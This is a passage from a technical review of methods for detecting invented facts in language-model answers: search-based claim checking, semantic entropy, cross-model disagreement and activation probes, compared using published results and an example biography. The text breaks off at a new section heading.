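A language model first splits the text into individual claims. The first sentence makes two claims, that Berg was a Swedish botanist and that she was born on 3 May 1854. The second makes two more, one about the school and one about the book. The third is an opinion, so the checker drops it. Each claim has to include Berg's name, because a search for "she published a book in 1889" would find nothing useful.

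The checker then writes a search query for each remaining claim, or uses the claim itself as the query, and collects the results. Say a museum's website describes Berg as a Swedish botanist, gives her dates as 1851–1920 and mentions that she taught in Uppsala, and a library catalogue lists the moss book under 1889. A language model compares each claim with these results. It should mark the claims about her profession and the book as supported and the birth date as contradicted. The claim about the girls' school is unverifiable because the website doesn't say where in Uppsala she taught.

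Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. Two of the four claims are supported, so the score is 50%. Tools treat unverifiable claims differently. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which scores long answers, counts them as unsupported. *JointCQ* counts them as free of hallucination in its tests. The claim about the girls' school would therefore fail under VeriScore and pass under JointCQ.

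VeriScore makes one model call per sentence to extract claims, then one search and one more model call for each claim. Berg's biography has three sentences and four claims, so checking it takes seven model calls and four searches, while a harm classifier would need one call.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The practice of scoring a long text by its individual facts goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which had language models write biographies and measured the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. Whole sentences were too coarse to score, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Having people check one biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model judges each fact against retrieved passages.

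Retrieval brought ChatGPT's estimate of factual accuracy much closer to the human one. Human checkers found that Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% when it judged the facts from memory and 47.6% when it was given retrieved Wikipedia passages.

For each generator, the best automatic version came within two points of the human score. But these scores are averages, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Random guessing came within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's score because that score was near 50%. A tool can therefore rank generators well and still be too unreliable to correct a particular sentence.

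SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Search, so it can cover subjects that Wikipedia doesn't. It also rewrites vague claims and removes irrelevant ones. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAFE can need 13 calls for a single claim: two for those steps, five to write queries, five to search and one to give a verdict. Berg's four claims could therefore take 32 model calls and 20 searches, not counting the calls that split the text.

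Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims not worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number". It also split one statement about a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place. VeriScore's extractor reads the neighbouring sentences, so it needs no rewriting step, and it keeps only claims that evidence could settle. Three annotators compared the two tools' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 comparisons.

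With commercial models, VeriScore cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. That is more than half of what Min and colleagues paid people to check each biography, although the answers were much longer than the biographies. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned small open models to do the same work more cheaply. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure and runs it with GPT-5.

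### Fewer calls and shorter waits

In the *VeriFastScore* tests (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), an average answer had 14 sentences and yielded 23 claims. VeriScore made 14 model calls to extract the claims, ran 23 searches, and made 23 more model calls to reach the verdicts, which took about 100 seconds in all. VeriFastScore runs one search per sentence and gives all the results to a small fine-tuned model, which lists the claims and verdicts in a single call. Berg's biography would need three searches and one model call.

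The faster tool cut the average time from 104 seconds to 23. Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold speed-up, but these averages imply about 4.5. The tool's scores for whole answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 18%, and missed 15%.

*JointCQ* keeps a separate search for each claim but writes the claims and the queries in one pass, so Berg's biography would take about five model calls and four searches. Using the claims themselves as search terms, instead of the written queries, lowered F1 for hallucinations by 4.8 points. The full system judged 74.2% of answers correctly on a test in English and Chinese, and 80.6% on a Chinese one.

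Another way to save money is to try a small model first, much as Anthropic runs a cheap screen before an expensive classifier. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails* (2026), a small model settles a claim if it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports it. Only the remaining claims go to a larger model.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, kept VeriScore's steps but ran them in parallel. The extractor can process all the sentences at once, then all the searches can run together, then all the verdicts. The wait therefore depends on three consecutive stages instead of 60 separate calls. This cut the average time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, fast enough to use VeriScore as a reward in training.

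Much of the original delay was therefore an engineering problem. But running calls in parallel doesn't reduce their number, and Chen and colleagues kept a pool of servers running a 70-billion-parameter model to handle them. Users would also notice a five-second wait if the application held back the answer until the check finished.

Zheng and colleagues reduced the number of searches with EAVer, a tool that groups claims about the same person or thing. Berg's four claims would form one group. If the model is highly confident about every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group and writes a short note on the results, which it can reuse for later claims. EAVer averaged 3.1 searches per answer, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore.

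Skipping searches makes the check depend on the model's memory again. On one test, EAVer's verdicts on high-confidence claims were right 85% of the time.

### Search compared with memory

Zheng and colleagues also compared checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers whose claims people had labelled. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over this test and another.

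| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, from memory | 0 | 0.71 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | 0 | 0.72 | 58% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 0.65 | 53% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 0.62 | 34% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 0.61 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 0.65 | 64% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 0.74 | 64% |

EAVer did best but still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. More surprisingly, GPT-4.1 working from memory had a higher macro-F1 than FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, which all used GPT-4.1 with searches. FActScore and VeriScore caught more errors than GPT-4.1 alone, so their lower macro-F1 suggests that they also rejected more true claims.

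This counts against a strong version of premise 4, which holds that a checker must get its information from somewhere else. For many claims in ordinary answers, checking against a large model's memory works about as well as using an older search pipeline. But the comparison is rough, because the tools extracted different claims and the test scored only claims that matched the human list.

Memory and quick searches both do worse on specialist material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied research reports written by AI systems, where one claim may depend on several papers. Their checker, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, which relies on short search snippets. The test could favour their checker, because auditors revised a label when a checker made a better case than the existing one,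 so its own arguments may have influenced some of the labels.

Human labels are unreliable here too. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims from their own fields and hid some with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of the hidden claims contained errors, so rejecting all of them would have scored 80%. When the specialists instead reviewed the evidence and arguments that AI checkers had submitted, their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds.

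### Claims that change when a checker splits them

One answer in Rajendhran and colleagues' study described the challenges of navigating a rainforest, including unpredictable weather that can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and marked it unsupported. The verdict fits the extracted claim, but the answer attributed the rainstorms to unpredictable weather, not to navigation.

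Some statements can't be split into smaller claims without losing their main point. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that winning a karate championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm both the win and the reputation without establishing whether the win strengthened the reputation.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whole sentences where it can. It draws a graph of the people, things and dates that a sentence connects, then counts the links between the two that are furthest apart. In the first sentence about Berg, her profession and her birth date both link directly to her, so the distance is two and the tool checks the sentence whole. In the second, a path runs from Uppsala to the school, to Berg, to the book and to 1889. Those four links exceed the tool's limit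 of three, so it would check each link separately, with the full sentence still available to the model. It searches again only for links that remain unsettled. Wang and colleagues report that it had the best average score among the tools they compared, across five underlying models.

### Missing, conflicting and copied evidence

Search results seldom contradict a claim outright, so a checker often can't distinguish a false claim from an obscure true one. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. For another 40%, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no result mentioned the two together.

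Sources can also conflict. FActScore assumes that they don't, but even on Wikipedia, a table listed one award for the film *Kick* while a passage mentioned several. Conflicts affected only 7 of the 320 claims in Song and colleagues' sample, but they cause errors where they occur. Rajendhran and colleagues found that mixed search results could flip a verdict. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. Pages about him mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, so a model can easily misread the year.

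Copied errors are harder to notice. If a reference book misprints Berg's birth year as 1854 and four websites copy it, a search finds five sources for the wrong year and perhaps one museum page with the right one. A checker that counts sources would accept the error. Several verdicts can also depend on the same page. In the older pipelines that Zheng and colleagues examined, 23.5% to 66.5% of the links returned for an answer were repeats.

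A developer can give some sources priority. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches trusted collections first, then the open web, and returns an apology if neither supports an answer. Someone has to choose the trusted collections for each subject. The system also persistently accepted false premises in users' questions.

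### Verdicts without evidence

Searching for evidence also has trouble with claims about events too recent for anyone to have written about. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had two language models write 92 news stories containing false details, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts that morning. A search can't find a report denying the eruption, because nobody else has mentioned it.

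Yao and colleagues split GPT-4o's stories into 697 claims, 532 of them false, and had GPT-4o check them. When it checked from memory, it gave no verdict, a wrong verdict or faulty reasoning for 80% of the claims from local stories, compared with 39% for national and international ones.

Adding search results cut the share of claims without a verdict from 45% to 16%. Correct verdicts with no faulty reasoning rose from 49% to 69%, but wrong verdicts also rose, from 4.7% to 13%. All of the improvement came from false claims, where the share of correct verdicts rose from 38% to 70%, while on true claims that share fell from 87% to 67%. Search made the model more likely to call claims false, including true ones, which fits the pattern in Zheng and colleagues' comparison.

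For 114 claims, the search returned nothing. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 of those verdicts were right, though six of those 64 were right for the wrong reasons. Most of the claims were false, so answering "false" every time would also have scored well. Yao and colleagues suspect that the prompt encouraged guessing, because it introduced a list of search snippets even when the list was empty.

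Zheng and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about newer models. When Claude Opus 4.8 had no search results and had to label every claim supported or unsupported, it accepted 42% of the unsupported claims. GPT-4o's guesses leaned the other way, toward "unsupported", so how a model labels claims without evidence may depend heavily on how a developer words the task.

When a search finds nothing, ordinary software can label the claim "unverifiable" without calling the model. But empty results caused only 10 of the 92 wrong verdicts in Yao and colleagues' test. Irrelevant results caused 55, and recognising those takes a model's judgment.

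### A check that works with any generator

This pipeline, like a groundedness check, works with any generator, which could be a reason to doubt that factuality is harder to check from outside. Min and colleagues ran theirs on biographies written by 12 language models and by people, and Song and colleagues ran VeriScore on 16 models.

An automatic checker that is accurate on one system's text may be less accurate on another's. One of Min and colleagues' checkers came within 0.4 points of the human score for biographies written by ChatGPT but was off by 9.9 points for those written by Perplexity AI, a search-based assistant. A developer who changes systems would need to test the checker again.

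The pipeline also depends on evidence that other people write and keep up to date, and on a search service whose results change. Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer on a fixed local collection partly to avoid such changes.

This pipeline still takes much more computation than a harm classifier, though the gap has narrowed since SAFE. EAVer runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the standard Llama Guard 3. It uses an average of about 2,500 tokens to check one answer, including grouping claims, searching and writing notes, while Llama Guard can output its classification in one word.

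## Using agreement between repeated answers as a sign of truth

When Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, he got three different dates. This suggests that we can check an answer without a search or reference document by asking the generator the same question several times and measuring how much its answers vary. A language model picks each word partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. If it has learned a fact well, one answer has most of the probability and keeps coming up, but if it is guessing, the probability is spread over many answers and each attempt tends to produce a different one.

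*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes an early detector based on this idea. It generates several extra answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with them. In one version, a language model checks whether each extra answer supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the share of extra answers that don't support it. If three of five extra biographies of Anna Berg fail to support the claim that she taught at a girls' school, that sentence scores 0.6. On 1,908 sentences by GPT-3, 73% of which contained errors, the method found false sentences better than measures based on the generator's word probabilities.

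### Semantic entropy

Answers can differ in wording and still agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but comparing their words would wrongly count them as disagreeing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by measuring variation in meaning.

Their method first samples several answers to a question, usually ten. A language model then compares the answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If p_k is the share of answers in group k and there are K groups, the semantic entropy is

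SE = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_K ln p_K).

Suppose a developer asks a generator ten times when Berg was born. If nine answers mean 1851 and one means 1854, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If the answers are split evenly among five different years, each group has a share of 0.2 and the entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones about 2.30. With a threshold of 1, the developer would flag the five-way split and accept the nine-to-one split.

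The score applies to the question as a whole, so a user who received the one answer of 1854 would get the same reassuring 0.33 as a user who received one of the other nine answers. Farquhar and colleagues reduce this problem by judging a separate answer, which they generate with little randomness so that it is usually the most probable one.

The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

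Farquhar and colleagues' standard version weights each answer by the probability the generator gave it. A simpler version counts answers, as in the example above, and works about as well. It needs only the text of the answers, so developers can use it when they can't access the generator's probabilities.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023.

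### Short and long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used semantic entropy as a baseline on a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B. The paper also tested token entropy, which measures how widely the generator spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Token entropy needs no extra samples but does require those probabilities.

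| Test | Semantic entropy, AUC | Errors caught at a 10% false positive rate | Token entropy, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.81 | 55% | 0.84 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 40% | 0.69 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 39% | 0.71 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 26% | 0.65 |

The trivia test was probably easier than real use, because Obeso and colleagues removed borderline cases by keeping only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Some of the labels for long answers were wrong because a model with web search had produced them. But a probe reached 0.87 on the same LongFact answers, so labeling errors can't account for most of semantic entropy's weakness there.

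Agreement is harder to measure in long answers than in short ones, because a model can continue a passage in different ways that are all true. To score a name or date, Obeso and colleagues kept the text before it, had the model continue from that point ten times, and grouped the continuations. After "She taught in", the model might write "Uppsala", "a girls' school" or "the 1880s", which would count as disagreement even though all three could be true. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by turning each claim into questions, such as "Where did Anna Berg teach?", and sampling three new answers to each. Their method beat two simpler ones on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, but Obeso and colleagues didn't test it.

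Errors in a long answer can also make later errors look more certain. If a biography has falsely stated that Berg studied in Lund, the model may name the same Lund professor every time it continues the text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found this pattern in four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as common. The study compared false claims only with each other, so it doesn't show how many a detector would miss, but lower entropy should make the later ones harder to tell from true claims.

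### Cheaper and more accurate measures

Sampling ten answers per question takes a lot of compute, and several groups have tried to reduce it. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with less compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts semantic entropy from the generator's activations, which an external check has no access to.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, need only the original answer and its token probabilities. They compute the token entropy at every step, then take the mean and the maximum over the answer. The maximum matters because an invented date may involve one very uncertain token among many easy ones. They convert both numbers into percentiles of a reference collection of token entropies, and the score is

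√(percentile of the mean × percentile of the maximum).

An answer whose mean is at the 60th percentile and whose maximum is at the 96th would score √(0.60 × 0.96), or about 0.76.

Villani and colleagues compared this single-answer score with semantic entropy on short answers, using 80 combinations of models and question sets. The single-answer score did better in 72% of the combinations, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. Both methods were fairly weak on newer models. For GPT-4o mini, the single-answer score had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.74, and semantic entropy had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.65. Some of this weakness may come from bad labels, because a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, labelled the answers.

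Combining several kinds of consistency may improve accuracy. *BEACON* (2026) adds measures such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased and whether the model's written reasoning is consistent. Its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone on the same data. Unlike semantic entropy, BEACON has to be trained.

### False answers that don't vary

Suppose the generator learned Berg's birth year from the websites that copied a misprint. It might answer 1854 ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0, the same as for a fact it had learned correctly. Agreement shows that the generator's probability is concentrated on one answer, and training on a repeated error has that effect just as much as training on a repeated truth. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and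 doesn't address errors learned this way.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how consistent and inconsistent errors change with model size. They counted an error as consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more.

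Consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the total. If a small model made 30 inconsistent and 10 consistent errors on a set of questions, and a larger one made 10 of each, the share that resampling can't catch would rise from a quarter to a half. The check would be less useful on the larger model, even though that model would be more accurate. This may partly explain why semantic entropy does worse on GPT-4o mini than it did on the models of 2023.

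Tan and colleagues report that semantic entropy has AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. The low AUCs on consistent errors follow almost directly from the definition, because an error that never varies has an entropy near zero. The AUC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary and so have higher entropy than these errors. A more informative result is that detectors that don't use resampling, including probes, also did worse on consistent errors.

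### Asking a different model

A second model may not have learned the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the generator's answers with those of other models. Their total uncertainty is

1 − average similarity between the generator's answers and the other models' answers.

If the generator always answers 1854, its answers don't differ from one another. But if only one of four other models also answers 1854, and different years count as completely dissimilar, the total uncertainty is 0.75.

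In their main tests, Hamidieh and colleagues kept the number of samples the same, taking two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one. The new measure did better on average than the baseline, a close relative of semantic entropy, on all ten tasks. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss-safeguard, it raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

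The gain was small on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers. Misconceptions that the models share could also limit the gain, and the researchers acknowledge that models trained on similar data may agree on an error.

Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

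Models' errors can overlap more on specialised material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Forecasts may exaggerate this overlap, because an unexpected event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

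Tan and colleagues' results look much more encouraging. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Part of the difference is that Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted those that the second model answered correctly. If the second model got 70% of the first model's errors right and repeated the same mistake on 60% of the rest, the two would share only 18% of the first model's errors. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, and many models can choose the same plausible one.

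Checking an answer with a second model is therefore useful, but agreement among several models is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources. A second model helps most when it is more accurate than the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

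### What resampling requires

To use semantic entropy, a developer needs the user's prompt and the ability to rerun the generator on it. The generator's randomness must be on so that its answers can vary. Otherwise it would repeat the same answer, even if that answer were a guess. However, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that too much randomness inflates the entropy. The entropy threshold therefore has to suit both the generator and its settings.

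Ten extra answers take about ten times the computation of the original answer if they are equally long. If all ten differ in meaning, grouping them takes 45 comparisons, each in two directions. For Berg's biography, which makes four factual claims, Farquhar and colleagues' method for long answers would need at least 12 new answers, plus calls to extract claims, write questions and compare answers. The new answers are short, though, and the generator can produce them in parallel.

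Comparing repeated answers doesn't require the developer to build a document store, pay for searches or gain access to activations. The check reads only text, but it isn't fully separate from the generator, which it has to query repeatedly.

The method doesn't work on text alone. If someone pastes in a biography of Berg without the prompt or the name of the model that wrote it, a checker can't generate more samples to compare. It could turn each claim into a question and ask another model, but the variation in the answers would measure that model's uncertainty, not that of the model that wrote the biography. If the other model's training data didn't cover Berg, its answers about her birth year would vary whether or not the biography was correct.

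## Reading a model's internal activations for invented facts

Asking a generator ten times when Anna Berg was born shows how uncertain it is about the year. The generator computes its word probabilities from its activations, so a probe on those activations might detect the same uncertainty in a single answer. Anthropic's probe for weapons advice adds almost nothing to the cost of running Claude, and a probe for invented facts could add as little. To train one, a developer needs labels that show which facts are invented.

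### Why a model might represent what it knows

A language model processes text through a series of layers that each update the activations for every token. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes what typically happens when a model correctly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers add information about Obama to the activations at his name. Middle layers carry that information to the end of the sentence, where upper layers extract the city, Honolulu. If the name hardly appeared in the training data, the early layers have little to add. The model still has to output something, so it may name a plausible city.

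In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, activations at a person's name were about 5% smaller when the model gave a wrong answer that had little to do with that person than when it answered correctly.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for such traces in the newer model Qwen3.6-27B. A single internal feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.81, and an ordinary probe reached 0.89, but the difference could be due to chance. Switching off 200 features made the model invent more, as its wrong answers about known subjects rose from 62% to 77% and its correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The features therefore seem to influence the answers, but nobody has shown that adjusting them makes a model more accurate.

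### Training a probe on names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues mainly studied probes and used semantic entropy as a baseline. They asked models for detailed answers about specialised topics, notable people, research literature and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, citations and similar items in each answer and looked them up using web search. It labelled each item as supported, not supported or impossible to settle, and the researchers counted the last two as invented.

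The labels mark items instead of claims because an item is a fixed stretch of the original text. Tools such as SAFE rewrite an answer into separate claims, which makes it hard to trace an error to specific tokens. A probe trained on items can also score each one while the model is still generating the answer.

The probe works like Anthropic's and gives every token a score between 0 and 1, using activations from a layer close to the model's output. An item's score is the highest score among its tokens.

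A label covers a whole item, although the mistake may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Training therefore minimises

(1 − ω) × (total loss over all tokens) + ω × (total loss over items, using each item's highest-scoring token)

and gradually raises ω from 0 to 1. At the start, every token in an invented item should score high. By the end, one high-scoring token is enough, while a real item is penalised if any of its tokens scores high. Since most tokens don't belong to any item, those that do count ten times as much in the token loss.

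A stronger version of the probe also uses LoRA, a technique that adds small sets of trainable weights to the layers beneath the probe to adjust their activations to suit the task. For the two main models, both from the Llama family, the training data consisted of about 25,000 labelled answers from five models.

### How many inventions the probes caught

The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B reading its own answers. Neither HealthBench nor MATH was part of the training data.

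| Test | Simple probe, AUC | Probe with LoRA, AUC | Errors caught by the LoRA probe at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

On LongFact, the LoRA probe caught nearly twice as many errors as semantic entropy. If a long answer contained 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented, it would catch about 14 of the invented ones and wrongly flag 8 of the 80 real ones. Obeso and colleagues still consider this too unreliable for production use.

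They also asked the models whether a sentence in their own answer contained a hallucination. This gave AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models to answer the question barely helped. The activations evidently contain information that the models' judgments don't reflect.

When the probe reads the activations of the model generating the text, LoRA changes the text too, because it changes those activations. A Llama-3.1-8B altered this way won only 36% of comparisons with the original. Adding a training penalty for departing from the original model's output raised the win rate to about half and lowered the probe's AUC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

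A more complex probe may not help much. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a neural network and reports better detection of invented items. However, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that linear and neural-network probes differed by at most 0.01 in AUC on four other benchmarks.

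### Where the truth comes from

The labels also contain errors. A person who independently checked 50 items agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample was so small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

In a larger check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 reworded passages from Wikipedia. The labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. It correctly labelled every planted error it picked out for checking, and missed the others because it never checked them. It probably does worse on real answers, because facts from Wikipedia are unusually easy to look up.

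These mistakes affect the test scores as well as the training. If the search can't confirm a real name, a probe that correctly accepts the name is marked wrong. When the stronger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, the AUCs rose by about 0.01, so the original scores may be slightly too low.

Training the probe therefore still relied on web search. Once trained, the probe checks new answers without searching, whereas a pipeline such as VeriScore has to search for each one.

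The probe can't have memorised much of what the searches found. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe has 8,193 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each, which is far too few to store a million birthdays. Nearly all the information it uses about particular people must come from the model's activations. The probe learns from the labels to recognise signs in those activations that the model has little basis for what it is writing. The same signs can appear when the model writes about people who weren't in the training data, so premise 3 doesn't rule out this kind of learning.

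### A separate model as the reader

A probe on the generator isn't an external check, but a probe can also run on a second model that reads the generator's text. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and tested it on the other models' answers. The AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those the probes achieved on their own models' answers.

A separate reader model with a probe is a serious challenge to the argument that factuality is hard to check from outside. It needs only the text of the exchange, so it counts as an external check and works even when the generator's provider returns nothing else. It also needs no document store, search or repeated samples. Premise 4 holds only in the weak sense that the reader learned its facts in training. The dependence on a particular model in premise 5 also matters less, because the developer chooses the reader and can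 keep it when the generator changes.

The check doesn't have to be slow either, because an 8-billion-parameter model, the same size as the standard Llama Guard 3, processes the finished answer once. The LoRA probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 68% of invented items in that model's own answers, at a 10% false positive rate. That is close to Llama Guard 3's recall on the harder of Meta's two tests. The tests are too different to show which check is better, but the factuality checker doesn't look drastically worse.

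The transfer results suggest that a second model computes many of the same features as the generator when it reads the generator's text. Researchers hadn't necessarily expected this, since *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had suggested that a generator's activations offer features that a second model couldn't obtain directly and efficiently from the text alone.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (October 2026), Gupta and Buscaldi tried to find the exact token at which an invention begins. A separate model reading the text could match or beat the generator at this, even when the reader was the smaller model. But the task is hard, and probes on the generators never exceeded an F1 of 0.35 for that token.

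In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave the reader models a source document along with the answer. Their probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on answers from six generators, and leaving a generator out of training changed the results by about 0.02 at most. When they asked the same reader models directly whether the document supported the answer, the AUCs were only 0.42 to 0.73, though they tried only one prompt. All six generators date from 2023, and the experiment tests whether the document supports the answer, not whether the answer is true.

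### What the reader has to know

Using activations doesn't solve the problem of the two biographies, because the reader computes its activations from the text alone. If it learned nothing about Berg in training, its activations will differ slightly between the 1851 and 1854 versions, but the difference won't indicate which year is right. A probe can still do well on real answers, because the reader learned many of the facts in them during training, and because generators tend to invent details about obscure subjects that the reader didn't learn about either.

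In the transfer experiment, larger readers did better on every generator's answers, while answers from larger generators were harder for every reader to judge. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger generator states true facts that a smaller reader has never learned, so the reader can't distinguish them from inventions. Larger readers may also have done better because they had more LoRA weights, and larger generators' answers may have been harder to judge because these models make a higher share of consistent errors, which Tan and colleagues found harder to detect.

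Experiments that give the reader a source document support the idea that a reader's knowledge limits its accuracy. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, compared seven readers with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. On answers with a source document, their AUCs ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. Rathmayr and colleagues' four readers, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, scored within 0.015 of one another. A small reader can apparently compare an answer with a document almost as well as a larger one, but it can't supply facts it never learned. Size mattered slightly more on a medical dataset, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the larger readers' biomedical knowledge.

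A developer who wants to check a leading commercial model this way would therefore need a reader with accessible activations and up-to-date knowledge comparable to the generator's. If a company replaced its chief executive after the reader's training ended, the reader would probably fail to flag the old name and might flag the new one. Obeso and colleagues didn't test this, but their method includes no way to give the reader newer information.

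A developer who replaces the model whose activations the probe reads has to train a new probe but can reuse the labelled answers. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Mistral's own, with AUCs within 0.02 of each other.

### False links between real things

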